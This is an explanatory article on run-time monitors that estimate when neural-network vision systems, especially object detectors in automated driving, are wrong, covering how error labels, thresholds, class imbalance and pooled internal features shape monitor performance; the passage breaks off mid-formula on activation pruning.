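# How vision systems estimate their own errors from internal features

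## What it means for a vision system to assess its own errors

Computer vision systems turn images into descriptions of what they show, such as the name of an object, the position of a car, or the distance to a wall. Most today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (weights) that developers set by training on labelled examples. These networks make mistakes, and researchers in introspection, or run-time monitoring, try to catch them while the system is running. They usually pair the vision model, here called the *base model*, with a smaller *monitor*. The monitor uses the numbers that the base model computes on the way to its answer to estimate whether that answer is wrong.

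A monitor has to estimate a vision system's error because nobody can measure it while the system is in use. During development, people draw a box around every pedestrian in a set of test images, and comparing the detector's output with these boxes (the ground truth) gives its error exactly, but no such boxes exist on the road. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, contrast this with many other systems, where a checking program can read the true state and compare it with the specification. They list four ways a detector's output can be wrong: it misses an object, reports a ghost object, gives the wrong class (a pedestrian labelled as a car) or gives the wrong size. A missed pedestrian is especially hard to detect because the output contains no box for the pedestrian, and therefore no confidence score to check. The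 monitor also has to be fast, because the car keeps moving between the start of an error and the alarm, and a late alarm may leave too little room to brake.

In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, escalated its inquiry into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles with Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reported the agency's concern that the system failed to detect glare, dust and other conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before a crash. NHTSA had reports of nine incidents that may be tied to the problem, one of them fatal. In many of the crashes it reviewed, the system had also lost or never detected a vehicle ahead. NHTSA has not yet confirmed these concerns.

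### Vision tasks and how to measure their errors

What counts as an error depends on the task. In *classification*, the system gives one label to a whole image, so its output is either right or wrong. A classifier usually computes a probability for each possible label, and the highest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), serves as its confidence score.

*Object detection* finds each object, draws a box around it and names its class. To judge a predicted box, evaluators compute intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Evaluators commonly accept a match at an IoU of 0.5 or more and count a true object with no match as missed. The usual summary score is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, evaluators sort the detections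 by confidence, plot precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found), and take the area under the curve. They then average these areas over all classes. Some versions also average over several IoU thresholds.

*Semantic segmentation* assigns a class to every pixel. The simplest score is the share of pixels classified correctly, but in a street scene that is mostly road and sky, a model can get every pedestrian pixel wrong and still score well. Evaluators therefore often compute intersection over union (IoU) for each class and average the results. *Depth estimation* predicts the distance to the surface at each pixel. Its error is the difference between the predicted and true distance, often expressed as a fraction of the true distance. Depth predictions have no natural cutoff between right and wrong, so someone has to choose a tolerance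 for a yes/no monitor.

### Layers, activations and embeddings

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. With L layers, the output for an image x is f_L(…f_2(f_1(x))…). In the simplest kind of network, each unit of a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function, often ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The results are *activations*, and the activations of the intermediate layers are the base model's internal features.

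In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a layer slides many small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, while later layers have coarser grids and respond to larger structures such as wheels or faces.

Whole grids are large, so many monitors first shrink them by *pooling*, which replaces each grid with its mean or maximum. A layer with 2,048 channels then yields 2,048 numbers, whatever the size of the image. A vector like this, summarising one input, is called an *embedding*. Pooling discards location, and a distant pedestrian who affects only a few cells of a grid barely changes the mean.

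### One image, from camera to alarm

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, describe a recent and fairly typical monitor for object detectors in automated driving. The researchers first train the detector on driving images and freeze its weights. They then run it on labelled images that it did not train on and compare its boxes with the true ones. A frame gets the error label 1 if the detector missed at least one object at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The monitor trains on the detector's internal features paired with these error labels.

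In use, a camera frame enters the detector's backbone, a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50, which processes it in four successive stages with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. While the detector goes on to output its boxes as usual, the monitor copies the activations at the end of each stage and averages each channel, producing four vectors of different lengths. A learned linear map brings the vectors to a common length, and an attention module (a component that learns how much weight to give each input) merges them into one embedding. A two-layer network then turns that embedding into a score for "error" and a score for "no error". If the error score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor has 1.8 million weights and runs in under a millisecond.

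The vehicle's designers decide what happens after an alarm. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman write in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that a car with a human fallback can hand over control, while a more automated one can start a minimum-risk manoeuvre. They also note that a monitor can work without intermediate activations, using the raw sensor data, the final output, or a mixture.

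The alarm in this example indicates only that the detector has probably missed something in the frame, not what or where. Ghost objects do not trigger the error label, so a frame in which the detector reports three imaginary cars but misses nothing counts as error-free.

### Flags, numbers and maps

A yes/no *error flag* of this kind is the simplest output, and it suits a system with a single fallback action. A monitor can instead output an *estimated metric value*, such as the predicted mAP or IoU for the current image. This distinguishes a slightly poor output from a useless one, and whoever deploys the monitor can choose the alarm level later. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a monitor that predicts a detector's mAP over a sliding window of images.

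The most detailed output is an *error map*, which shows where in the image the mistakes are. The survey by Rahman and colleagues includes a monitor for obstacle avoidance that identifies image patches where the base system fails. A robot could avoid a flagged patch and still use the rest of the image.

Some detection monitors attach a score to every predicted box. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) estimate six outcome probabilities for each box, covering a correct detection and several types of error. Scoring every box comes close to producing a map, but it leaves out objects that the detector missed altogether, because they have no box.

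### Scoring the monitor

A monitor also makes errors, and terms like "recall" and "false negative" can be confusing because they apply to both models. A *missed object* is one the detector fails to find, while a *missed error* is a wrong output the monitor fails to flag. For a monitor, *recall* is the share of the base model's errors that it flags, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that point to real errors. Suppose a detector fails on 50 of 1,000 frames, and a monitor raises 100 alarms, of which 40 are correct. The monitor's recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. Its other 60 alarms fall on the 950 good frames, so its false alarm rate is about 6%.

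These figures change with the alarm threshold, so researchers also report measures that cover all thresholds. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen non-error. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *AUPRC* is the area under the monitor's precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of errors in the data (0.05 in the example above), so AUPRC is hard to compare across datasets with different error rates. Another measure, the false alarm rate at 95% recall, is the share of non-errors the monitor flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of errors.

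A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many errors at the threshold in use. Keser and Knoll tested their monitor on a detector called DETR, using KITTI, a set of driving images from Germany. It obtained an AUROC of 0.912, against 0.891 for a simpler monitor that used only the last layer. At the chosen thresholds, however, the new monitor missed 21% of the error frames, while the simpler one missed 6%. Keser and Knoll attribute this to the small number of error frames, which favours some methods at a single threshold. But a car uses one threshold at a time, so the miss rates are closer than the AUROCs to what its passengers would experience.

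### Wrong, miscalibrated, unusual, uncertain

Four questions about reliability often get mixed up:

- Is this output wrong?
- Is the stated probability calibrated?
- Is the input unusual?
- Is the model uncertain?

Only the first is about the error itself, and answering it for a particular output is the job of an error monitor.

Calibration is a property of many outputs taken together. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.8. A classifier that assigns 0.7 to every image and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities are useless for finding its errors. An error estimator can also get better at separating wrong outputs from right ones without becoming better calibrated. Nakaya and colleagues compared two estimators of a detector's errors, one with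 access to internal features and one without, under 16 combinations of dataset, random seed and training stage. Internal features raised the AUPRC, a measure of how well an estimator separates wrong boxes from right ones, in 15 of the 16 combinations when averaged over error types. Each of three standard calibration measures improved in only 3 to 5.

*Out-of-distribution detection* checks whether an input is unusual compared with the training data. A model can still handle an unusual image correctly, or fail on an ordinary one because a pedestrian is small or half hidden. The camera checks in the Tesla investigation also assess the input, by testing whether the cameras have a clear view. Losing track of a lead vehicle is an error in the output, and it can happen in clear weather too.

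Uncertainty describes how a model spreads probability over the possible answers. One measure is normalised entropy, H = −Σ p_i log_c(p_i), where p_i is the probability of class i and c is the number of classes. It is 0 when all the probability is on one class and 1 when every class is equally likely. A model can be badly wrong even when its entropy is low. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks assigned about 4,000 of the pictures to a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

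An experiment with road signs shows how the four answers differ. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues trained seven classifiers to tell stop signs from "lorries prohibited" signs. On 400 held-out examples, all seven had precision and recall of 1.000 and were confident. The researchers then tested them on five other kinds of sign, such as "yield" and "roadworks ahead". None of these kinds had appeared in training, and neither label applied to them, so every answer was wrong. The classifiers' uncertainty varied widely. For LogitBoost, which uses a single boundary between the classes, mean normalised entropy stayed between 0.01 and 0.06 across the five kinds of sign. For a Gaussian process method, which averages over many plausible boundaries, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.93.

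When LogitBoost classifies a yield sign, the input is unusual and the output is wrong, but the model is confident. A calibration check on the two familiar signs would have shown no problem, because the classifier was confident and always right on those.

Grimmett and colleagues use the term *introspective capacity* for the ability to attach an appropriate confidence to any test case, so that mistakes come with high uncertainty. They argue for it with the example of a robot that can stop or go, where p is its estimated probability that a pedestrian is in the way. If a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of C, the expected loss is C × p for going and 1 − p for stopping, so the robot should stop whenever p exceeds 1/(1 + C). This threshold is 0.25 when C is 3 and 0.01 when C is 99. Raising C to such values guards against errors near p = 0.5, but the robot would still go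 if the classifier gave a real pedestrian a probability of one in a million.

The researchers acknowledge limits to their preferred remedy, averaging over many plausible boundaries. Random forests, which average over many decision trees, gave uncertain answers on the detection tasks even when they were right. The classifiers were least uncertain about the unseen 70 km/h sign, probably because it looks like the "lorries prohibited" sign. A new kind of object may not be far from the training data in the space where the classifier measures distance.

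### Where the idea came from, and the word "self"

The term *robotic introspection* goes back at least to Morris's 2007 thesis, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*. Morris proposed that robots mapping mines and tunnels should track their own computational state as well as their surroundings, so that they could respond to failing hardware or to software built on invalid assumptions. Grimmett and colleagues later narrowed the term to a classifier's confidence.

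The two-part design has a separate origin in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (2014), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues criticised vision systems for failing abruptly and without warning. They paired a base system, BASESYS, with a failure predictor, ALERT. ALERT was meant to work for any vision system, unlike an earlier evaluator for human pose estimation that used features specific to that task. The researchers recorded how well BASESYS did on each training image, then trained ALERT to predict that result from 14 generic descriptions of the image, such as colour, texture and line patterns. ALERT was a classifier when the result was yes/no and a regressor when it was a number, such as the share of correctly labelled pixels. Daftry and colleagues later applied the scheme to navigating a small drone.

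In its general form, ALERT estimates how difficult an image is without using the base system's internals. It can therefore work with different base systems, and a robot can reject a bad frame before running the base system on it. The drawback is that confidence measures from the base system itself often predicted failure better than ALERT did. Adding the two scores together worked better than using either alone, so each contained information that the other lacked.

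One objection to any trained monitor is that if a second model can learn where the first one fails, that knowledge should be used to improve the first. Zhang and colleagues answer that some base systems do not learn at all, and that recognising a bad segmentation gives little help in finding the right one among an astronomical number of alternatives. Their monitor also used whole-image features that were hard to build into the base system. The objection is stronger when there are only two labels, because knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. In that case, they say, the monitor's job is to find images on which the answer cannot be trusted, such as a greyscale photograph when the question is whether something is red.

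This reply is weaker for a monitor that reads a neural network's own features, because the base model does learn and already has those features. The labelled images used to train the monitor could also have been used to train the base model. The point about segmentation still holds, as does the same paper's point that ordinary training rewards correct labels but does not explicitly reward confidence that tracks the likelihood of failure. The best way to divide a fixed number of labelled images between the two models probably depends on the task.

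A second model, with its own weights and training, does the assessing, while the base model examines nothing. The second model has learned a statistical link between its inputs and the base model's failures. ALERT uses only the record of the base model's mistakes, which supplied its training targets. A monitor such as Keser and Knoll's is closer to self-assessment because it also uses evidence from inside the base model at run time. Its alarm is still a prediction made without ground truth, and it is reliable only while the link between features and failures stays roughly as it was in the training data.

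## Turning the model's mistakes into training labels

A monitor learns from a record of the base model's successes and failures, which developers have to produce first. In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues call this record an error dataset. For each annotated image, it pairs the frozen base model's internal features with an error label.

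### Why the images have to be new to the base model

A model makes far fewer mistakes on its training images than on others, because training adjusts its weights until its outputs agree with those images' annotations. An error dataset built from the training images would therefore contain few failures, and these would be unrepresentative, because the images a model still gets wrong after training tend to be very hard or badly annotated. The model's features may also differ from those it produces on new images, because it has partly memorised the training images.

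The usual solution is to hold some annotated images back from the detector's training. Yatbaz and colleagues use 60% of each driving dataset to train the detector, 20% to produce the monitor's training labels, and 20% to test the monitor. With a small dataset, this leaves the monitor few errors to learn from. KITTI has 7,481 images with public annotations, so the monitor gets about 1,500. The researchers count roughly ten error-free frames for every error frame, so fewer than 150 of those images are examples of failure.

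Neighbouring frames in driving video are nearly identical, so if one frame trains the detector and the next supplies a label, the second image is hardly new to the detector. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2021) took only one frame per video from BDD, a large set of American driving videos. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) kept each 20-second scene within a single split of nuScenes, a dataset with laser-scanner (LiDAR) recordings.

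*TRIM* does not specify which scenes were used to train its detector, a ready-made model called CenterPoint. The monitor was trained on 700 scenes and had its final test on another 150. If the detector was trained on the same 700, the monitor learned from features of scenes the detector had already seen. The detector failed on 14.1% of frames in the 700 scenes and 15.3% in the other 150, so the training labels did not lack errors, but similar error rates do not guarantee similar features.

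### From outputs to labels

For a classifier the label is simple: 1 if the predicted class differs from the true class, and 0 otherwise. (Some monitors learn a number instead, the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.)

A detector outputs a list of boxes, so evaluators must first match boxes to objects. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) counts a detection as correct if it meets the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 and has the right class, and if no earlier detection has been matched to the same object. Any other detection counts as false, including a second box on the same car.

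Rahman and colleagues turn the result into a label by way of mAP. They compute it separately for each frame and apply

label = failure if per-frame mAP < λ, otherwise success.

They set λ at the k-th percentile of the per-frame scores, so that k% of frames score below it, and leave k to be chosen for each application. Yatbaz and colleagues use the same rule but fix λ at 0.5.

Keser and Knoll drop mAP because averaging over classes can hide a single missed object. Their missed-object label marks a frame as an error if any true object remains unmatched, so it requires only matching detections to true boxes. They match each detection to the true box of the same class with the highest IoU, again with a minimum of 0.5. A pedestrian detected as a car therefore counts as a missed pedestrian.

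*TRIM* narrows this label to the road ahead, considering only road users up to 50 m in front of the vehicle and up to 5.5 m to either side. It ignores detections with a confidence of 0.1 or less and matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground. A frame counts as an error if any road user in this area has no detection of the right class within 3 m.

Matching by IoU allows less position error for small boxes than for large ones, while matching by centre distance allows the same error for both. Shifting a box sideways by a third of its width reduces its IoU with the original to exactly 0.5. In a camera image, a box 20 pixels wide around a distant pedestrian reaches that limit after a shift of about 7 pixels, while a 200-pixel-wide box around a car can be off by 66. The centre-distance rule ignores the predicted size of the object. Its 3 m limit is also most of the width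 of a traffic lane, so a detector could place a cyclist in the wrong lane and still get credit for finding them.

### The same frame under two labels

Suppose a frame contains ten cars and one pedestrian. The detector finds nine of the cars and the pedestrian, and makes no false detections. For cars, precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.9, so the average precision is 0.9. For pedestrians, it is 1. The frame's mAP is (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95, which is a clear success if the threshold is 0.4. But the missed-object label is "error", because one car has no matching detection.

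The table adds four more cases, again with a threshold of 0.4.

| What the detector does | mAP | mAP label | Missed-object label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 9 of 10 cars and the only pedestrian | 0.95 | success | error |
| Finds all 10 cars, misses the only pedestrian | 0.50 | success | error |
| Finds the only car and the only pedestrian, plus three ghosts of each class with higher confidence | 0.25 | failure | no error |
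| The same, but the ghosts have lower confidence | 1.00 | success | no error |
| Finds everything, but every box has an IoU of only 0.55 | 1.00 | success | no error |

In the second row, the missed pedestrian halves the score, but the frame still passes. If the threshold were 0.5, the score would exactly equal it, and one missed car would make the frame fail. Yatbaz and colleagues warn in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) that a single misdetection can change a frame's mAP drastically and flip its label.

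In the third row, only the mAP label reflects the ghosts. Rahman and colleagues present this wider coverage as an advantage of per-frame mAP, which responds to misses, false detections and badly placed boxes. The fourth row shows a limit to that coverage. Average precision ranks detections by confidence, so a ghost that ranks below every correct detection of its class has no effect on it, even though a car may still brake for that ghost.

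The missed-object label treats poor localisation unevenly. A box with an IoU of 0.55 counts as a full match, while a box at 0.45 leaves its object unmatched and makes the whole frame an error, as if the detector had found nothing there. The mAP in the table has the same limitation because it uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5. Versions of mAP that average over several thresholds would penalise the loose boxes in the last row.

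In *Failing to Learn* (2017), Ramanagopal and colleagues counted only misses, partly because detectors at the time produced far more misses than false detections, and partly because test drivers easily notice false detections when the car stops or swerves for no reason. They looked for failures in recordings from test drives, using disagreements between video frames and between two cameras rather than annotations. The second reason is a good one when a safety driver is on board, but it is much weaker for an alarm in an unsupervised car, where braking hard for an object that isn't there is itself a hazard.

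### Where to put the threshold

A percentile threshold fixes the share of failures in advance. With k = 20, a fifth of the frames count as failures however good the detector is (unless many frames tie at the threshold). Rahman and colleagues trained a weaker and a stronger detector on BDD, with overall mAPs of 0.331 and 0.499, and for any given k the rule assigns both the same proportion of failures. The proportion also stays the same if developers improve a detector and recompute λ. Fixing the share guarantees the monitor enough failures to learn from, but "failure" then means only "among this detector's worst frames". For a very good detector, those might be frames with one distant car missing.

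The guarantee also holds only for the data used to set the threshold. If developers keep λ and move the detector to a city where detection is harder, the share of failures can rise well above k%.

A fixed threshold means the same thing for every detector and dataset, but the number of failures and the difficulty of the monitor's task vary with both. Yatbaz and colleagues measured this effect with the YOLOv8 detector. They raised the mAP threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 while using the same type of monitor, and retuned the training settings each time.

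| mAP threshold | KITTI: AUROC | KITTI: errors missed | BDD: AUROC | BDD: errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.950 | 6.5% | 0.865 | 38.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.920 | 8.3% | 0.818 | 32.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.841 | 36.5% | 0.798 | 38.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.638 | 44.3% | 0.750 | 28.4% |

On KITTI, changing only the definition of failure takes the monitor's ranking from near-perfect to not much better than guessing. According to the researchers, a higher threshold counts subtler errors as failures, such as missed distant objects, which may have little to do with safety, while a very low one labels serious errors as successes. They did not use more extreme thresholds because the labels became too lopsided to learn from.

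They settle on 0.5 as the best compromise. The KITTI results partly support this choice, since the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) peaks there. On BDD, however, AUROC is highest at 0.4, and the other two measures, F1 and the share of missed errors, are best at 0.7. More generally, AUROCs from two papers are hard to compare if the papers define failure differently, even when the dataset and the detector are the same.

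### Learning from rare errors

When errors are rare, a monitor can get a low training loss by never raising an alarm. With 100 error frames and 900 error-free ones, it would be right on 90% of them. Developers have three common ways to prevent this, and they often combine them.

*Weighted cross-entropy* gives more weight to mistakes on the rarer label. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers, −log q, where q is the probability that the monitor gives to the correct label. Keser and Knoll multiply the loss on error frames by the ratio of error-free frames to error frames, which is 9 in this example. Yatbaz and colleagues weight each label by n/(2 × n_c), where n is the number of frames and n_c is the number with that label. This gives a weight of 5 for error frames and 0.56 for error-free frames. The ratio is again 9, so the two formulas differ only in overall scale.

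*Focal loss* reduces the influence of easy examples, whatever their label. The formula is −α(1 − q)^γ log q, where q is the predicted probability of the correct label, α is the class weight and γ controls the strength of the effect. At γ = 0 it is ordinary weighted cross-entropy, and a frame with q = 0.5 has about 6.6 times the loss of a frame with q = 0.9. At γ = 2 the ratio is about 164, so the many error-free frames that the monitor already classifies correctly with high confidence have almost no effect on training. In Yatbaz and colleagues' experiments with pruned activations, γ = 5, the highest value they tried, worked best at every pruning level on KITTI, where the labels were imbalanced. On BDD, where the labels were roughly balanced, γ = 0 worked best at four of the five levels.

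*Balanced sampling* changes how often each frame is used to train the monitor. Rahman and colleagues draw failures and successes equally often, so in the example each error frame is drawn nine times as often as each error-free one. *TRIM*, where 13.5% of training frames contain errors, uses both a balanced sampler and focal loss.

None of these methods adds information. If the 100 error frames include two missed cyclists at night, the monitor is trained repeatedly on those two scenes and may memorise them. Rebalancing also changes what the monitor's score means. If training gives each error nine times its natural weight, a score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of one to nine, or a 10% chance of error. Developers have to correct the score if they want a real probability, or else choose the alarm threshold using data with the natural error rate.

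### When the annotations are wrong

Mistakes in the ground truth carry over into the error labels. Yatbaz and colleagues found distant objects in KITTI scenes that counted as neither detected nor missed, because the annotations were partial or wrong. They suspect that such objects make the monitor less reliable, since the activations may indicate an object where the label has none.

With an mAP label, a gap in the annotations can turn a correct detection into an apparent error. For example, a frame might contain perfectly detected cars and three pedestrians, only one of whom the annotators marked. The detector correctly finds all three pedestrians but is more confident about the two unmarked ones. Those two count as false positives, so the average precision for pedestrians drops to 1/3 and the frame's mAP to 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, the frame is labeled a failure.

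The missed-object label avoids this problem because it ignores extra detections. It has the opposite problem, though, because a frame counts as error-free when the detector and the annotators both miss the same pedestrian. The monitor then learns not to raise an alarm on such frames, and in testing a justified alarm would count as false.

Keser and Knoll show two KITTI frames in which their monitor raised an alarm although the label was "no error". One frame contains unannotated distant vehicles and the other an unannotated bicycle. They suggest that the alarms point to gaps in the annotation rather than to real failures of the monitor. This reading is generous, because the detector had found the unannotated objects in both frames. Adding the missing boxes would not by itself have created a missed object, so the alarms would still have been false. Such alarms may help find bad annotations,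 but that is not the same as catching the detector's errors.

### What the designer commits to

The choice of label determines which errors matter, often through details that seem minor. To compare KITTI with BDD, researchers merge the original object classes into vehicles and people. Yatbaz and colleagues count cyclists as vehicles in one of their example scenes, whereas Keser and Knoll count them as people. If a detector finds nine cars and a pedestrian but misses a cyclist, mAP is 0.95 when cyclists count as vehicles and 0.75 when they count as people. Yatbaz and colleagues describe a real frame that their label marks as error-free although the detector missed a cyclist whom the car could have hit.

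The missed-object label would catch that cyclist, but it also marks crowded scenes as errors more often. If a detector finds each object with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it misses something in about 10% of frames with two objects and 64% of frames with twenty. A monitor can then predict the label fairly well by estimating how busy the street is. *TRIM* reports that its error frames do tend to contain more objects. A car has to drive through busy streets, so a monitor that raises an alarm on all of them is of little use.

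Restricting the label to a corridor reduces this effect and concentrates on objects the car might hit. In *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues had already objected that existing monitors mostly treat all perception errors as equal. But the corridor relies on assumptions about speed and direction. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 m in 1.8 seconds, so on a motorway a vehicle can be outside the label's range and still close enough to matter. The corridor also excludes a child 6 m to the side who is running towards the road.

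A label could instead reflect the consequences of an error. Yatbaz and colleagues propose grading errors by severity, and some monitors already predict ordered bands of mAP rather than a yes/no label. Rahman and colleagues mention planner-centric metrics, which score a detector by how its errors affect the vehicle's planned path. Thresholding such a metric would give a label much closer to what passengers care about, but it would tie the monitor to one planner.

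Trying out several definitions takes fairly little computation, because developers can store the detector's outputs and repeat only the matching and the training of the small monitor. *TRIM* tested matching limits from 1 to 4 m. Stricter limits raised the AUROC, but the false alarm rate at 95% recall stayed roughly flat, so a designer who looked only at AUROC would overestimate the benefit for a car set to catch nearly every miss.

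## Reading an object detector's features

Once the errors are labelled, the designer has to choose which of the detector's internal values to give the monitor as input. For a KITTI image, the last stage of a ResNet-50 backbone produces 2,048 channels, each a grid of a few hundred cells. That makes nearly a million activations per frame, with only about 1,500 frames for training the monitor. A model with a separate weight for every activation could memorise those frames. Most designs therefore compress the activations first, and they differ mainly in which information they discard.

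### From activation maps to an error probability

Let a_c(x, y) be the activation of channel c at position (x, y) on a grid with H rows and W columns. Three pooling operations are common:

- mean_c = (1/HW) Σ a_c(x, y)
- max_c = the largest a_c(x, y) on the grid
- std_c = √[(1/HW) Σ (a_c(x, y) − mean_c)²]

The table applies them to three tiny activation maps, with a slash between rows.

| Activation map | Mean | Maximum | Standard deviation |
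|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 / 3 3 3 / 0 0 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 0 0 0 / 0 9 0 / 0 0 0 | 1 | 9 | 2.83 |

Mean pooling gives the same result for all three maps, while the maximum and the standard deviation distinguish an even response from a concentrated one. None of the three operations records position, so moving the 9 to a corner doesn't change their results.

Joining the results for all C channels gives an embedding v with 3C numbers, or 6,144 for the last stage of ResNet-50. A small network then turns v into a probability of error p:

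h = ReLU(W₁v + b₁), p = σ(w₂·h + b₂), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

Training on the error labels sets the weights W₁ and w₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. A toy example without the hidden layer h uses a single channel, with weights of −2 for the mean, 0.3 for the maximum and 0.5 for the standard deviation, and an offset of −1. The flat map gets an error probability of 0.06, the row of threes 0.20 and the single peak 0.75. A real monitor works the same way with thousands of inputs, and its individual weights are rarely this easy to interpret.

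### Pooled features on KITTI and BDD

Rahman and colleagues built this kind of monitor in their per-frame mAP study. Their detector was Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. They trained it to find people and cars in KITTI and BDD, once with a ResNet-18 backbone and once with the deeper ResNet-50. The monitor pooled the last convolutional layer and estimated the probability that the frame's mAP was below the threshold.

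They compared these features with four other inputs. Two came from the detector's output: the number of detections with confidence above 0.5 and their mean confidence. The other two came from separate networks, one trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and one on Places365 (photographs of different kinds of scene). These networks processed the same image but used nothing from the detector. The table gives the AUROC of each monitor when training and test images came from the same dataset.

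| Monitor input | KITTI, ResNet-18 | KITTI, ResNet-50 | BDD, ResNet-18 | BDD, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of detections | 0.128 | 0.110 | 0.368 | 0.363 |
| Mean confidence | 0.320 | 0.358 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
| ImageNet network | 0.851 | 0.831 | 0.744 | 0.734 |
| Places365 network | 0.799 | 0.823 | 0.753 | 0.744 |
| Mean of every convolutional layer | 0.890 | 0.764 | 0.814 | 0.798 |
| Last layer: mean | 0.876 | 0.822 | 0.800 | 0.777 |
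| Last layer: maximum | 0.887 | 0.819 | 0.811 | 0.790 |
| Last layer: mean and standard deviation | 0.879 | 0.855 | 0.815 | 0.791 |
| Last layer: mean and maximum | 0.898 | 0.841 | 0.818 | 0.793 |
| Last layer: all three | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.820 | 0.795 |

Using all three kinds of pooling consistently raises the AUROC over the mean alone, but only by 0.018 to 0.026. In two of the four columns, another internal feature does slightly better. Averaging every layer works well except on KITTI with ResNet-50, where the AUROC falls to 0.764. That embedding is very long and KITTI has few training frames, so overfitting is a likely cause.

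Even the monitor with an AUROC of 0.902 flagged only 59.1% of the failures at the chosen threshold. When Rahman and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 detector and its monitor on BDD and tested them on KITTI, the AUROC fell to 0.587, yet the monitor flagged 81.4% of the failures. The low AUROC suggests that it caught this many by flagging most frames, including good ones, although they present the higher share as a sign that the monitor becomes more useful in an unfamiliar environment. If the ROC curve is concave, as is usual, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.587 that flags 81.4% of failures must also flag at least 64% of the good frames. Transfer from KITTI to BDD worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.825 for the same backbone.

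### Does the monitor read the detector or the scene?

The detection count has an AUROC of only 0.110 on KITTI with ResNet-50. A score that far below 0.5 is informative, because reversing its sign gives an AUROC of 1 − 0.110 = 0.890. Rahman and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated here from their published table. The reversed count would beat every learned feature in that column, including the three-way pooling at 0.846. With ResNet-18 it would reach 0.872, below the learned features' 0.902.

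Rahman and colleagues expected crowded scenes to cause failures, so they treated a high count of detected objects as the warning sign. On KITTI, however, low counts seem to go with failure. This is probably partly because their failure label depends on a frame's mAP, which falls much more when the detector misses one car out of two than one out of ten. Missed objects also lower the count directly, so the count reflects the detector's behaviour as well as the scene. When the label is based on missed objects instead, high counts can go with failure, as they did in TRIM. An alarm based on low detection confidence did worse than guessing there, with an AUROC of 0.436, and Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that crowded frames tend to have a higher top confidence score.

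On KITTI, then, a monitor could do well by recognising the kind of scene. The ImageNet network's result fits this reading, since it reaches 0.831 with ResNet-50 without any information about what the detector computed. The internal features have a clearer lead on BDD. Three-way pooling reaches 0.820 and 0.795 there, compared with 0.632 and 0.637 for the reversed count and 0.734 to 0.753 for the outside networks. Some of that lead may come from the backbone's training on street images, which the outside networks did not have, rather than from traces of the detector's mistakes.

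The results for the move from KITTI to BDD rule out simple counting as the explanation. The object count has an AUROC of 0.465 with ResNet-18 and 0.497 with ResNet-50, both close to chance, while the pooled features reach 0.856 and 0.825. The Places365 features are nearly as good with ResNet-18, at 0.837, but fall to 0.637 with ResNet-50. A more direct test, which Rahman and colleagues did not run, would check whether the monitor still ranks failures higher among frames with equal numbers of objects.

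A monitor that only recognises difficult scenes can still prompt a car to slow down, but it would flag much the same frames for any detector. It would also fail when the detector misses an object in a scene that looks easy.

### Full activation maps, with and without pruning

In their 2023 study, Yatbaz and colleagues kept the position information that pooling discards. Their monitor took the full activation maps from the detector's last backbone layer and processed them with a second convolutional network, a ResNet-18. The detector was FCOS, which predicts boxes without a separate proposal step.

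They also tried *activation shaping*, which Djurisic and colleagues had devised for out-of-distribution detection. The idea is that weak activations mostly add clutter. Pruning sets every activation below the p-th percentile of the frame to zero:

x′_i = x_i if x_i ≥ t_p, and 0 otherwise,

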